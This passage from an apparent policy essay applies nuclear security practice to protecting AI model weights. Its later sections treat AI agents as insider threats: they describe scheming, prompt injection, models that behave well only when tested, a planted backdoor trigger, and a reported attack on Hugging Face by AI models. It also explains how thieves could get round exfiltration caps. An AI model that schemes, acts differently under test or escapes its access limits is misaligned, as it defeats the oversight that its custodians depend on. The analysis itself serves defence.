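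If Congress created similar offences for weights, they would at least cover copying, because a person who copies information acquires it even though the owner still has it. They would also cover attempts and conspiracies, so the FBI could arrest an insider before the file left the building. But prosecutors can already do much of this. Federal law punishes stealing trade secrets for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison. Without a born-secret rule for AI, the FBI was still able to arrest the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Under either law, a foreign intelligence officer working from abroad has little reason to fear prison in the United States.

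The Act also lets the government seek an injunction against anyone who is about to break it. This works against a magazine with an office and a publication date, but it is less useful against a thief, who usually gives no warning.

Secrecy law probably does more to prevent theft through its rules on access. Nobody may lawfully see Restricted Data without official approval, and the wartime bomb project also gave each person only the information their job required. Quist reports that this practice, known as *compartmentalisation*, significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Compartmentalisation did not keep out every spy. For weights, the equivalent would be to let fewer people and AI agents copy the file. A company can do that without a law, but a law could force a careless company to do it.

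Secrecy can also slow rivals who are trying to make the same discovery. In 1940, before any law required it, physicists in the United States agreed to hold back a paper on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The paper indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

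The physicists' silence helped because the Germans made a mistake that the paper would have corrected. Secrecy did not stop Morland and Phillips, who made no comparable mistake. A rival AI developer does not even need to find the same weights, since it can train a different model with similar abilities. An American secrecy law could stop a second American company from publishing such a model, but it would not bind a company in China.

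### The cryptography dispute of 2026

The US government is now trying to limit what AI companies do with their own discoveries in a field that the Atomic Energy Act does not cover. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two new attacks that researchers had found with one of the company's models. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

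Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

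*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had agreed. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

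The same two sources said the NSA is considering stricter rules, which might require people in the AI industry to hold a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so a discovery about encryption is not born secret, and a binding rule would need another legal basis. So far the government seems to have relied on requests, as it did with *Scientific American*.

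Some of the consequences would resemble those of nuclear law. One of the sources told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that barred them from seeing it. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's role and called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue". Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in making a similar point about slowing legitimate research.

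Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Soghoian, since a third could presumably do the same. But the government only needs the methods to stay secret until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the methods might stay secret for a few months, which would help but would not cover the whole transition.

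A pause in research is harder to justify than secrecy about its results, because it leaves attackers abroad free to continue while American companies stop looking for weaknesses that defenders need to know about. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. But a pause does prevent the theft of findings the research would have produced, which matters if the companies cannot protect them.

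Anthropic and OpenAI say they have also tightened security around their most capable models. That may help more than keeping the findings secret, because someone who stole the weights of a model that had found these weaknesses could use it to find them again.

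## Guarding and counting: physical protection and material accounting

Secrecy law can punish a thief, but nuclear sites also have to guard their plutonium. American sites combine physical protection (fences, walls, alarms and armed guards) with material accounting, which can reveal that someone got past the guards. The Department of Energy (DOE) writes the rules for government sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes them for licensed private plants.

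### Sorting material by quantity and form

The DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August, sorts nuclear material into four categories, and Category I gets the most protection. The category depends on the amount of material and its *attractiveness*, meaning how easily a thief could make a weapon from it. The table gives the smallest amounts that count as Category I.

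| Form | Plutonium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapons | Any | Any |
| Metal and weapon parts | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| High-grade materials, such as oxides and strong solutions | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Low-grade materials, such as weak solutions | Never Category I | Never Category I |

Two kilograms of plutonium metal is Category I, but the same amount in a weak solution is only Category IV, because a thief would have to carry off at least 80 litres of liquid and then extract the plutonium.

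The NRC's threshold for Category I is five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, so two kilograms of plutonium also meets the threshold.

A thief might also combine several small stocks to reach a higher category. DOE sites have to consider this possibility, which the order calls *roll-up*, wherever it is plausible.

Protection requirements are stricter for Category II material than for Category III. NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces the treaty rules for material in storage during international transport. Category III material needs only an area with controlled access. Category II material needs an area under constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices and surrounded by a physical barrier with few entrances, or an area with equivalent protection.

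### Detection, delay and response

A fence will not stop a determined group for long, but it can slow them down while guards are on their way. The guards can stop a theft if

$$t_{\text{delay}} > t_{\text{response}}$$

Here $t_{\text{delay}}$ is the time the thieves still need, after the first alarm, to reach the material and get away with it, and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the guards need to check the alarm and arrive in force. Suppose the guards take five minutes and the whole theft takes eight. An alarm on the outer fence gives the guards enough time, but if the first alarm is on the vault door, when the thieves need only three more minutes, the guards arrive too late.

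This is why sites put sensors near the perimeter and strong walls close to the material. One US federal regulation requires certain licensed sites to watch a lit strip along the perimeter, so that armed guards can respond as soon as someone crosses it. Cars have to park outside the strip. The *material access area* is further in, and its walls, floor and roof are barriers. *§ 73.45 Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems* requires the site to detect attempts to enter this area without authorisation. The material may also be kept in a vault, a windowless enclosure built to delay forced entry.

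These layers are less independent than they look. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that they all provide detection or delay, which are useless without a response. For example, an extra fence only slows a theft if no guards come.

Guards can also act after the thieves have left. DOE requires its contractors to have procedures for pursuing suspects across jurisdictional lines. Pursuit is worthwhile because the plutonium is in one place, and recovering all of it undoes the theft.

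### The attacker a site must defeat

The number of guards and the strength of the walls depend on who might attack. The *design basis threat* is the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. For theft from licensed sites, the public version in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and may come in several groups through several entrances. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, vehicles and possibly help from an employee, who might disable alarms or join the attack. The site must also prepare for an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. The public text does not give the number of attackers.

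DOE has a separate design basis threat for the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons agency. Under the August order, other parts of the department work out the number, equipment and tactics of likely attackers for each site. Contractors may do the analysis, but only federal officials can accept a security risk. An AI company currently decides how much risk to take with its weights, but state custody could change who makes that decision.

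Sites test their guards with mock attacks, called *force-on-force* exercises. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting required security training exercises at Category I plants from four a year to at most three, including at least one force-on-force exercise. The proposal would also replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance", a standard the NRC considers functionally equivalent. The agency estimates that the whole package, most of which concerns other matters, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final version for 12 January 2027.

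Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, thinks the aim of the proposed changes is "simply to save reactor owners money". His criticism is mainly about power reactors, where the chief worry is sabotage. But DOE also gives cost as a reason for its new order, so state custody would not remove cost from decisions about security.

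The NRC's proposal also says the design basis threat focuses on non-state actors, such as terrorists. It cites this as one reason to let staff view sensitive security information on networked computers, which current rules restrict to standalone machines. A custodian of frontier weights would probably want to tighten such rules instead, because foreign intelligence services are among the likeliest thieves. The threat description for government weapons sites is not public and may assume stronger attackers.

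RAND's highest security level for AI models, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable intelligence services. AI Frontiers describes how one of them might attack. Hackers would probe the network while recruiters looked for agents on the staff and a logistics team tried to tamper with the hardware. A physical assault would be a last resort, whereas the nuclear regulation lists armed assault first and cyber attack last. A state custodian could adopt the nuclear practice of writing down a threat and testing its defenses against it, but it would need to describe a very different threat.

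### The material balance

Guards can miss a theft, especially if an employee takes a little at a time. To find such losses, a plant periodically measures all its material and calculates the *inventory difference*:

$$\text{ID} = \text{BI} + A - R - \text{EI}$$

BI is the beginning inventory, $A$ is what the plant has added since then, $R$ is what it has removed, and EI is the ending inventory that staff actually measure. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. Its books say it should have 105. Staff measure 104.5, so

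$$\text{ID} = 100 + 20 - 15 - 104.5 = 0.5\ \text{kg}$$

When a plant measures its plutonium, the total may be half a kilogram less than its records show, even if none has left the building. NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* explains that plants which process nuclear material should expect some difference. Scales and laboratory tests are imperfect, clerks make mistakes, and some material stays in the equipment. The difference can also be negative, meaning that the plant measures more plutonium than its records show.

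The plant therefore has to estimate how large a difference measurement errors alone could produce. It combines the uncertainties in all its measurements into one standard deviation, the *standard error of the inventory difference*. Under eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, a Category I plant must investigate and report a difference that is more than three times the standard error and also more than 200 grams of plutonium. (For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the second limit is 300 grams.)

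The half kilogram is well over 200 grams, so whether it counts as an alarm depends on the standard error. If the standard error is 0.1 kilograms, the limit is 0.3 kilograms and the plant must investigate. If it is 0.2 kilograms, the limit is 0.6 kilograms and the half kilogram is treated as ordinary error. The dividing line is a standard error of about 167 grams.

The regulation also requires a plant to keep its standard error below 0.1 percent of its *active inventory*, which is the sum of the four quantities in the formula, excluding material that has not changed. In the example that sum is at most 239.5 kilograms, so the standard error must be under about 0.24 kilograms. If the errors follow a normal curve, a theft of half a kilogram would have only about an 18 percent chance of triggering an alarm at a plant right at this limit, compared with about 98 percent at a plant with a standard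 error of 0.1 kilograms.

Large plants have a harder problem, because the permitted error grows with the amount of material. With an active inventory of ten tonnes, the standard error could be almost ten kilograms. The alarm limit would then be almost 30 kilograms, enough plutonium for several bombs. The rule also requires a physical inventory only once every six months.

Plants therefore also test individual steps of the process for losses. For the most portable weapons-usable material, these tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting, within three working days, a sudden loss of two kilograms of plutonium or five of uranium-235. Staff also check a sample of the sealed items to confirm that they are present and intact.

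An inventory difference within the limits does not rule out theft. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero is not evidence that nobody has stolen anything. A thief might take half a kilogram in a period when the scales read half a kilogram too high. Someone might also falsify the records, so the accounting system must be able to detect falsification by any single employee and by certain pairs working together.

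### A complete theft that balances to zero

A weight file is much easier to measure than plutonium in a pipe. A computer can calculate a *hash*, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file, and a changed hash shows that somebody has altered the file. In this respect the file resembles a sealed item. According to the NRC, a site that holds only sealed items should have an inventory difference of exactly zero, and any other result is a serious problem.

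This precision does not help against copying. Suppose a company starts the month with a two-terabyte weight file, and an intruder copies all of it. The company adds nothing and deletes nothing, and at the end of the month it still has two terabytes:

$$\text{ID} = 2 + 0 - 0 - 2 = 0\ \text{TB}$$

The hash is correct too. The balance would have been the same if nobody had touched the file.

Material accounting depends on the conservation of matter, because a plant loses whatever a thief gains. For the same reason, if the police find half a kilogram of missing material and can show that it came from the plant, the plant has accounted for that loss. But a company that recovers a stolen drive with its weights on it learns only that there was a theft, not whether the thief made another copy before the drive was found.

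Three working days is also too long for weights. That is quick for a plutonium plant, but a thief with a fast internet connection could copy a weight file and pass it on in that time.

### Counting copies and recording access

A custodian could count authorised copies instead of terabytes. A register would list where each copy is, who is responsible for it and when it is deleted. DOE sites do something similar with *material balance areas*, parts of a facility that each have their own boundaries and account. The nuclear formula would still work, so a company that had twelve copies, made three and deleted five should have ten.

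If the register lists ten copies and a search finds only nine, a drive may have been physically stolen. If the search finds eleven, somebody has made a copy without recording it. In a plutonium plant, an apparent gain probably comes from a measurement error, but an extra copy of the weights may mean that an insider is preparing to take them out. For weights, a negative difference, where more is found than was recorded, can therefore be as alarming as a positive one.

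The register would cover only machines the custodian can search, so it could reveal an extra copy on the company's own servers but not one in a foreign data centre. It would also have to update automatically, because every group of chips running the model holds a copy of the weights in memory, and the number of groups changes as the company starts and stops servers.

Logging access gives a better chance of noticing the copying itself, because nobody can copy a file without reading it. The custodian can record which person or program reads the weights, when they read them, and how much they read. Nuclear plants similarly have an alarm for "an indication of a flow" of material "where there should be none" (eCFR).

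Suspicious reads may be hard to spot. The company's own software reads the weights whenever it starts the model on a new server, so a thief who uses that software may leave a record that looks ordinary. An intruder who controls the machine may also be able to delete the log. The usual remedy is to send the records immediately to a separate system that other people run. The nuclear rules apply the same principle by keeping accounting staff independent of those responsible for production. Someone also has to check the log promptly, because even an accurate log is of little use if it is first read after a theft.

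### Limiting outbound data

The closest substitute for conservation of matter is a limit on how much data can leave the building. A thief elsewhere who wants a full copy needs all of it to cross the boundary, and the custodian can measure and restrict what crosses. For a file of size $S$ and an outbound rate $r$, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{S}{r}$$

At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours. An intruder could start in the evening and finish before the staff came back. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a month, the same transfer takes

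$$T = \frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{100\ \text{GB per month}} = 20\ \text{months}$$

The cap works like a very thick wall, increasing the delay from hours to months, so even a slow investigation has time to succeed. The response is also simpler than at a nuclear site, because the custodian only has to cut the connection to leave the thief with an incomplete file.

Delay is also more useful for protecting weights than plutonium, because newer models will probably have overtaken a stolen one after 20 months, while stolen plutonium would still work just as well in a bomb.

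The twenty-month estimate assumes that the thief can use the whole allowance. If the company's own work takes 90 of the 100 gigabytes, the theft would take almost 17 years, unless the thief can hide stolen data inside the ordinary traffic. But a thief can also shrink the file from two terabytes to half a terabyte by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts the theft to five months at the full allowance. The resulting model is usually somewhat worse but may still be very useful.

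Keeping the weights at several sites creates a version of the roll-up problem. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each may send out 100 gigabytes a month, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each. The full theft then takes two months, or about two weeks with the smaller file. The custodian would need to limit the total amount of data sent out across all sites.

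The cap must also be hard to change. An intruder who controls the server can raise a cap that is only a setting on it. A separate device that the server cannot reconfigure would be safer, as would a connection that physically cannot go faster. A low cap is easiest to accept at a research site, since a model with millions of users may need to send out much more than 100 gigabytes a month.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. DOE's controls on nuclear material include monitoring at exits, and radiation detectors can help find plutonium on a person who is leaving. A drive emits no radiation, so a weights site would have to ban personal devices and search people.

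A model's answers can also leak some information about its weights. AI Frontiers reports that researchers extracted chunks of one OpenAI model using only queries. A cap limits the total volume of answers but does not filter out those useful to a thief.

### Guards and fences around a data centre

AI Frontiers suggests that a government AI project could keep its weights in data centres modelled on *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, the sealed buildings where American agencies handle highly classified material. These have thick walls, armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks, and zones where phones and USB drives are banned. It expects such a project to need even more security than most of these buildings have.

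Guards at such a site could stop someone from carrying off a server or attaching a device to the network. They would also protect the chips, which a thief cannot copy, and the staff, whom an attacker might threaten. Walls and distance would help against *side-channel attacks*, in which a spy learns about a model by measuring its computers' power use or electromagnetic signals.

Guards could also protect encryption keys. An encrypted backup of the weights is a little like plutonium in a weak solution, because a thief cannot use it without the key. The custodian could store such backups under lighter protection and concentrate the guards on the hardware that holds the keys. That hardware needs its own protection because a data cap that delays the weight file for 20 months would not noticeably delay a typical key, which is only 32 bytes long.

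An attacker who breaks into a data centre's network can copy the weights without passing a fence or a guard. A cyber attack on a plutonium plant might disable alarms or falsify records, but somebody would still have to carry the metal out past guards who might stop them.

Guards also let in authorised engineers and deliveries of new equipment. A guard who inspects a delivery truck is unlikely to find a flaw that a foreign intelligence service has hidden in a server. AI Frontiers therefore says the project would have to investigate its suppliers and test the hardware for back doors.

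## Two-person rules and the problem of the insider

Guards and fences do little against a thief who has permission to be inside. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were probably also responsible for the other thefts, which nobody noticed at the time. Guards themselves committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

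American nuclear forces try to stop insiders by forbidding anyone to work alone on a weapon and by continually checking whether the people who work on weapons are reliable.

### No one alone with a weapon

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) calls its version of the two-person rule the "two-person concept". At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or certain critical parts. Each must know the safety and security requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Anyone who sees such an act must stop it immediately and report it.

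The second person has to understand the work, so a guard who watches a technician without knowing what the task involves does not count. An unqualified person, such as a visiting repairer, may enter only for a specific task and with two qualified escorts who could recognise a wrong act.

The area where the rule applies is called a *no-lone zone*. A violation occurs as soon as one person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon unobserved, even if that person did nothing. Team members may briefly lose sight of a colleague who could not have reached anything important. For example, one member of a team of three may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon.

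When critical parts are stored in an unattended vault, locks can enforce the two-person rule. Each entrance may have two padlocks that no one person can open both of, or one lock that needs two separate combinations.

Other rules keep certain roles apart. The person who controls entry to a no-lone zone cannot serve as the second person for somebody inside it. People with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways of getting around a weapon's safeguards, may not join a pair that could reach a weapon. An AI company could similarly bar the engineers who maintain its security system from approving access to the weights.

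### Checking the people

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) describes how the armed forces choose who may work with nuclear weapons. An officer called the *certifying official* checks each candidate's security clearance and personnel file, interviews the candidate and has a medical reviewer assess their health records. Drug tests are mandatory. People with both access and technical knowledge hold *critical* positions and normally need a Top Secret investigation. Those with access but no technical knowledge, such as crane operators, hold *controlled* positions and need at least a Secret one. The programme does not cover people without access, such as cooks and clerks.

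The checks continue after certification. Supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and members must report problems in themselves and their colleagues. Investigators repeat the background investigation every five years. If a concern arises, the certifying official can suspend a member for up to three months at first, and up to a year in total. To remove someone permanently, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision.

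When a unit needs someone before the investigation is complete, the certifying official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim certification cannot serve together as a two-person team. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program applies similar continuous evaluation to people with access to nuclear explosives and certain materials.

These programmes miss some dangerous people. Bunn and Sagan point out that many thieves at non-nuclear sites showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they started the job. Colleagues may also notice warning signs and do nothing. One study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems found that 97 percent had already behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or colleague, but their organisations ignored the behaviour.

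A government can investigate its staff more thoroughly than a company can. The Defense Department gives random lie-detector tests to people in certain command-and-control positions, whereas American law forbids most private employers from using them. The tests' value is uncertain, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his. A licence could also require official investigations of staff at a private site.

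The military's reliability programme requires "allegiance to the United States", which would be awkward for AI companies with many foreign engineers. But the Air Force lets foreign nationals serve in two-person teams at allied bases if their own government runs an equivalent programme.

### When both people fail

A two-person rule gives no protection if both people are in the plot. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10 percent of crimes involved several insiders working together. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Even so, in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, no respondent rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

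Thieves can also force two honest people to cooperate. In 2004 the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves went to the homes of two managers dressed as policemen, took their families hostage and made the managers help them steal £26 million. Background checks could not have prevented this, because the managers were loyal until someone threatened their families.

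Sometimes both people are honest and make the same mistake. Two technicians who learned from the same faulty manual will probably both accept the same wrong step. They may also rely on the same unreliable equipment. Nuclear sites use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container, but researchers who tested 120 common types could defeat all of them, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. Two careful inspectors could examine such a seal together and both wrongly conclude that nobody had opened the container.

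A third person would make collusion harder. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guard forces use a three-man rule. Adding a third person does less to prevent a shared mistake, because that person may have had the same training as the other two.

### How many people have access

Collusion also depends on how many people have access. Suppose that each of $N$ authorised people has a probability $p$ of being corrupt, independently of the others. Then

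$$P(\text{at least one corrupt}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

$$P(\text{at least two corrupt}) = 1-(1-p)^N-Np(1-p)^{N-1}$$

The table uses $p = 1\%$, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| People with access | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt | At least three corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

A theft takes one corrupt person if people can act alone, two under a two-person rule, and three under a three-person rule. The table therefore gives the risk under each rule in the worst case, where corrupt people find each other and work together.

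With 100 people, a two-person rule cuts this risk from 63 to 26 percent. Cutting the group to ten without a two-person rule reduces it further, to 9.6 percent. Doing both brings it down to 0.4 percent, far lower than with a three-person rule among 100 people. When corruption is rare, the chance of at least two corrupt people is roughly $(Np)^2/2$, so a group a tenth of the size has about a hundredth of the risk.

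Better screening would have nearly the same effect. If it reduced $p$ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a group of 100 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of containing two corrupt people. But nobody can measure $p$ reliably, while a custodian can easily count the people with access and remove those who don't need it. The Department of Defense requires units to keep reliability positions to a minimum and review them every year.

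These figures assume that one person's corruption does not make another's more likely, which is often false. A corrupt engineer may recruit a friend, a foreign intelligence service may recruit two colleagues, or the same grievance may turn several people against their employer. Suppose that when exactly one person in a group of ten is corrupt, that person has a 10 percent chance of recruiting a colleague. The chance of having two corrupt people then roughly triples, from 0.4 to about 1.3 percent.

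Assigning partners at random makes collusion harder but may only delay it. If two of 100 people are corrupt, the chance that they are paired with each other is 1 in 99 on a given occasion, but about 64 percent at least once over 100 occasions. They can do honest work until they are paired. Random assignment therefore works better for access that people rarely need.

Bunn notes that a small guard force may also not have enough people to put two on every critical task. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Keeping two people at that post would take more than eight, so a group of ten would have little room for holidays and illness. A custodian of weights could avoid this problem by requiring pairs only for rare acts, such as exporting a copy.

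### Approving access to weights

In computing, the equivalent of the two-person rule is *multi-party approval*, in which the system blocks an action until someone else has approved it. In 2025 Anthropic described the version it uses for model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that time. The permission expires after a limited period.

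Requiring a second person's approval helps against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, since the outsider must also deceive or compromise the second person. It is less clear how well the rule works against an employee who has a legitimate reason to ask for access. Of insiders, Anthropic's security standard at the time, ASL-3, covered only "basic" ones, who can neither access the systems that process weights nor request access to them. It also excluded employees working for a foreign government. The approval rule still applied to the excluded employees, but Anthropic did not promise that its security would stop them. Nuclear practice is stricter, because the design basis threat for licensed sites includes an employee who helps the attackers.

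The second approver usually knows much less than the second person in a no-lone zone. An engineer might request an hour's access to fix a slow server. The approver can check that the server is slow but may not see what the engineer does afterwards. At one gigabit per second, copying weights compressed to half a terabyte takes about 67 minutes, so an hour is nearly enough, and connections inside a data centre are often much faster.

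Having someone watch the engineer work would not solve this. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, advises that escorts can help limit access to nuclear material but do not protect computer systems well enough. An observer can recognise someone removing a part from a weapon, but might not notice a short command that starts a program copying files in the background.

Approving a specific action would be safer than approving a period of access. The request could name the file, the program that will read it and the machine that will receive the copy. The system would then carry out only that action, and the engineer would never handle the weights directly. The approver would still have to trust the program, so somebody would need to review its code first.

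Changes to the weights are harder to judge than copies, because the approver cannot tell from the altered numbers what a change does. An engineer might add training examples that make the model drop its safeguards whenever a user types a secret phrase, and ordinary tests would probably never include that phrase. The approver needs to see the training data and code, and a hash showing that the deployed file is the one the approved training run produced.

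Software loads the weights onto new servers without any human request, so someone who can change that software can get around the approval rule. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to code that handles weights or security. It was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. These matter because an approval system gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off.

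Adding more approvers may make each of them less careful. Bunn discusses a model by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which guards rely on one another to catch problems. In the model, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and every additional guard makes each of them 15 percentage points less effective. If approvers behaved the same way, two would catch 84 percent of bad requests, three about 83 percent, and four only 76 percent.

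Bunn thinks a proportional decline is more plausible. If each extra approver made the others 15 percent less effective than before, two would catch 87 percent, three would catch 90 percent, and five would catch the most, about 92 percent. Bunn found no public data on how strong the effect is among guards. A custodian could get data on approvers by planting fake bad requests and counting how many they reject.

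### AI agents with access

Approvers also have to handle requests and code from AI. An *AI agent* is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands or editing files. An agent that can read or change the weights is an insider. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) count both employees and AI systems among those that may have privileged access inside an AI company. They worry particularly about *scheming*, in which a misaligned AI system covertly pursues its goals. After the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, a custodian cannot assume that an agent will stay within the limits it is given.

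An outsider could also take control of a well-behaved agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent would then resemble what the IAEA calls an "unwitting insider", someone who doesn't realise that an attacker is exploiting them.

Much of a personnel reliability programme does not apply to an AI agent, which has no police record, no debts and no family to threaten. The custodian can instead test the model in thousands of simulated situations, log every command and cut off its access within seconds. No employer can do all of this with a human employee. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

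Pairing two agents is much less useful than pairing two people if both agents run the same model. If two people each have an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 1 percent chance that training has given a model a hidden tendency to help thieves, the chance that two copies both have it is still 1 in 100, because they have the same weights.

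For two insiders, human or AI, with the same probability $p$ of being corrupt,

$$P(\text{both corrupt}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. It is 0 for independent people and 1 for a flaw in the weights that two copies share. Two different models probably fall somewhere in between, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the chance about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent people.

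If a model has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of 100 copies is corrupt is still 1 percent, compared with 63 percent for 100 people who each independently carry the same risk. But if the model is corrupt, all 100 copies are, and requiring two or even ten of them to agree gives no protection against that flaw.

A second copy can still catch some errors, because a model's output is partly random and the two copies may be working from different information. It may also reject a request that came from a prompt injection, if it has not read the same hidden instructions.

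In 2025 Anthropic was already using its Claude model to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If the same model wrote and reviewed a change, the review would be weaker than the two names on it suggest. The Air Force bans pairing two people who both have only interim certification. A similar precaution would be never to let one newly trained model be the only check on another.

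A custodian could also treat an agent like an unqualified visitor to a no-lone zone, so that two qualified people had to approve everything it did with the weights. This would soon become impractical. If agents made 1,000 requests a day and each request took one minute to check, each approver would spend almost 17 hours a day checking them. People under that pressure would probably start approving requests without reading them.

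It would be easier to keep agents away from the weight file. An agent does not need access even to its own weights, because the server's software loads them and the model only processes text. An agent that runs experiments can submit jobs to fixed software that people have already reviewed, which trains or tests a model and returns the results. The two human approvers would then handle only rare requests, such as exporting a copy or replacing the model that customers use.

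## Permissive action links and locks on model weights

A two-person rule protects a bomb only while the people holding it obey the rule. It would not stop mutinous soldiers or a foreign army from using a bomb they had seized. In the 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with permissive action links, or PALs, so that anyone who seized a weapon would still need a code held elsewhere. Encryption can similarly prevent someone who steals a weight file from using it without a key.

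### American bombs on allied bases

By 1960 many American nuclear weapons were in Europe with NATO units. They were legally in American custody, even when allied aircraft or missiles would carry them. Members of Congress who inspected the bases late that year doubted that this custody was real. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), chairman Chet Holifield called it "just a token custody on our part".

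Holifield worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers might seize the weapons. The physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control that Americans would keep.

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the options. Wiesner's report, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

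1. stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because that required a weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed a way to do this.

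On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of the five options that Wiesner had offered, which was to lock every weapon assigned to NATO. This would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. As a stopgap, some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for their arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes.

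Kennedy's order covered weapons held by both American and allied units, which was more than the committee wanted. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if an attack destroyed the headquarters that was supposed to send the code. The inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

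Wiesner answered this kind of objection by saying that the government could always give the number to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it was without a lock, but the lock would no longer restrain that officer.

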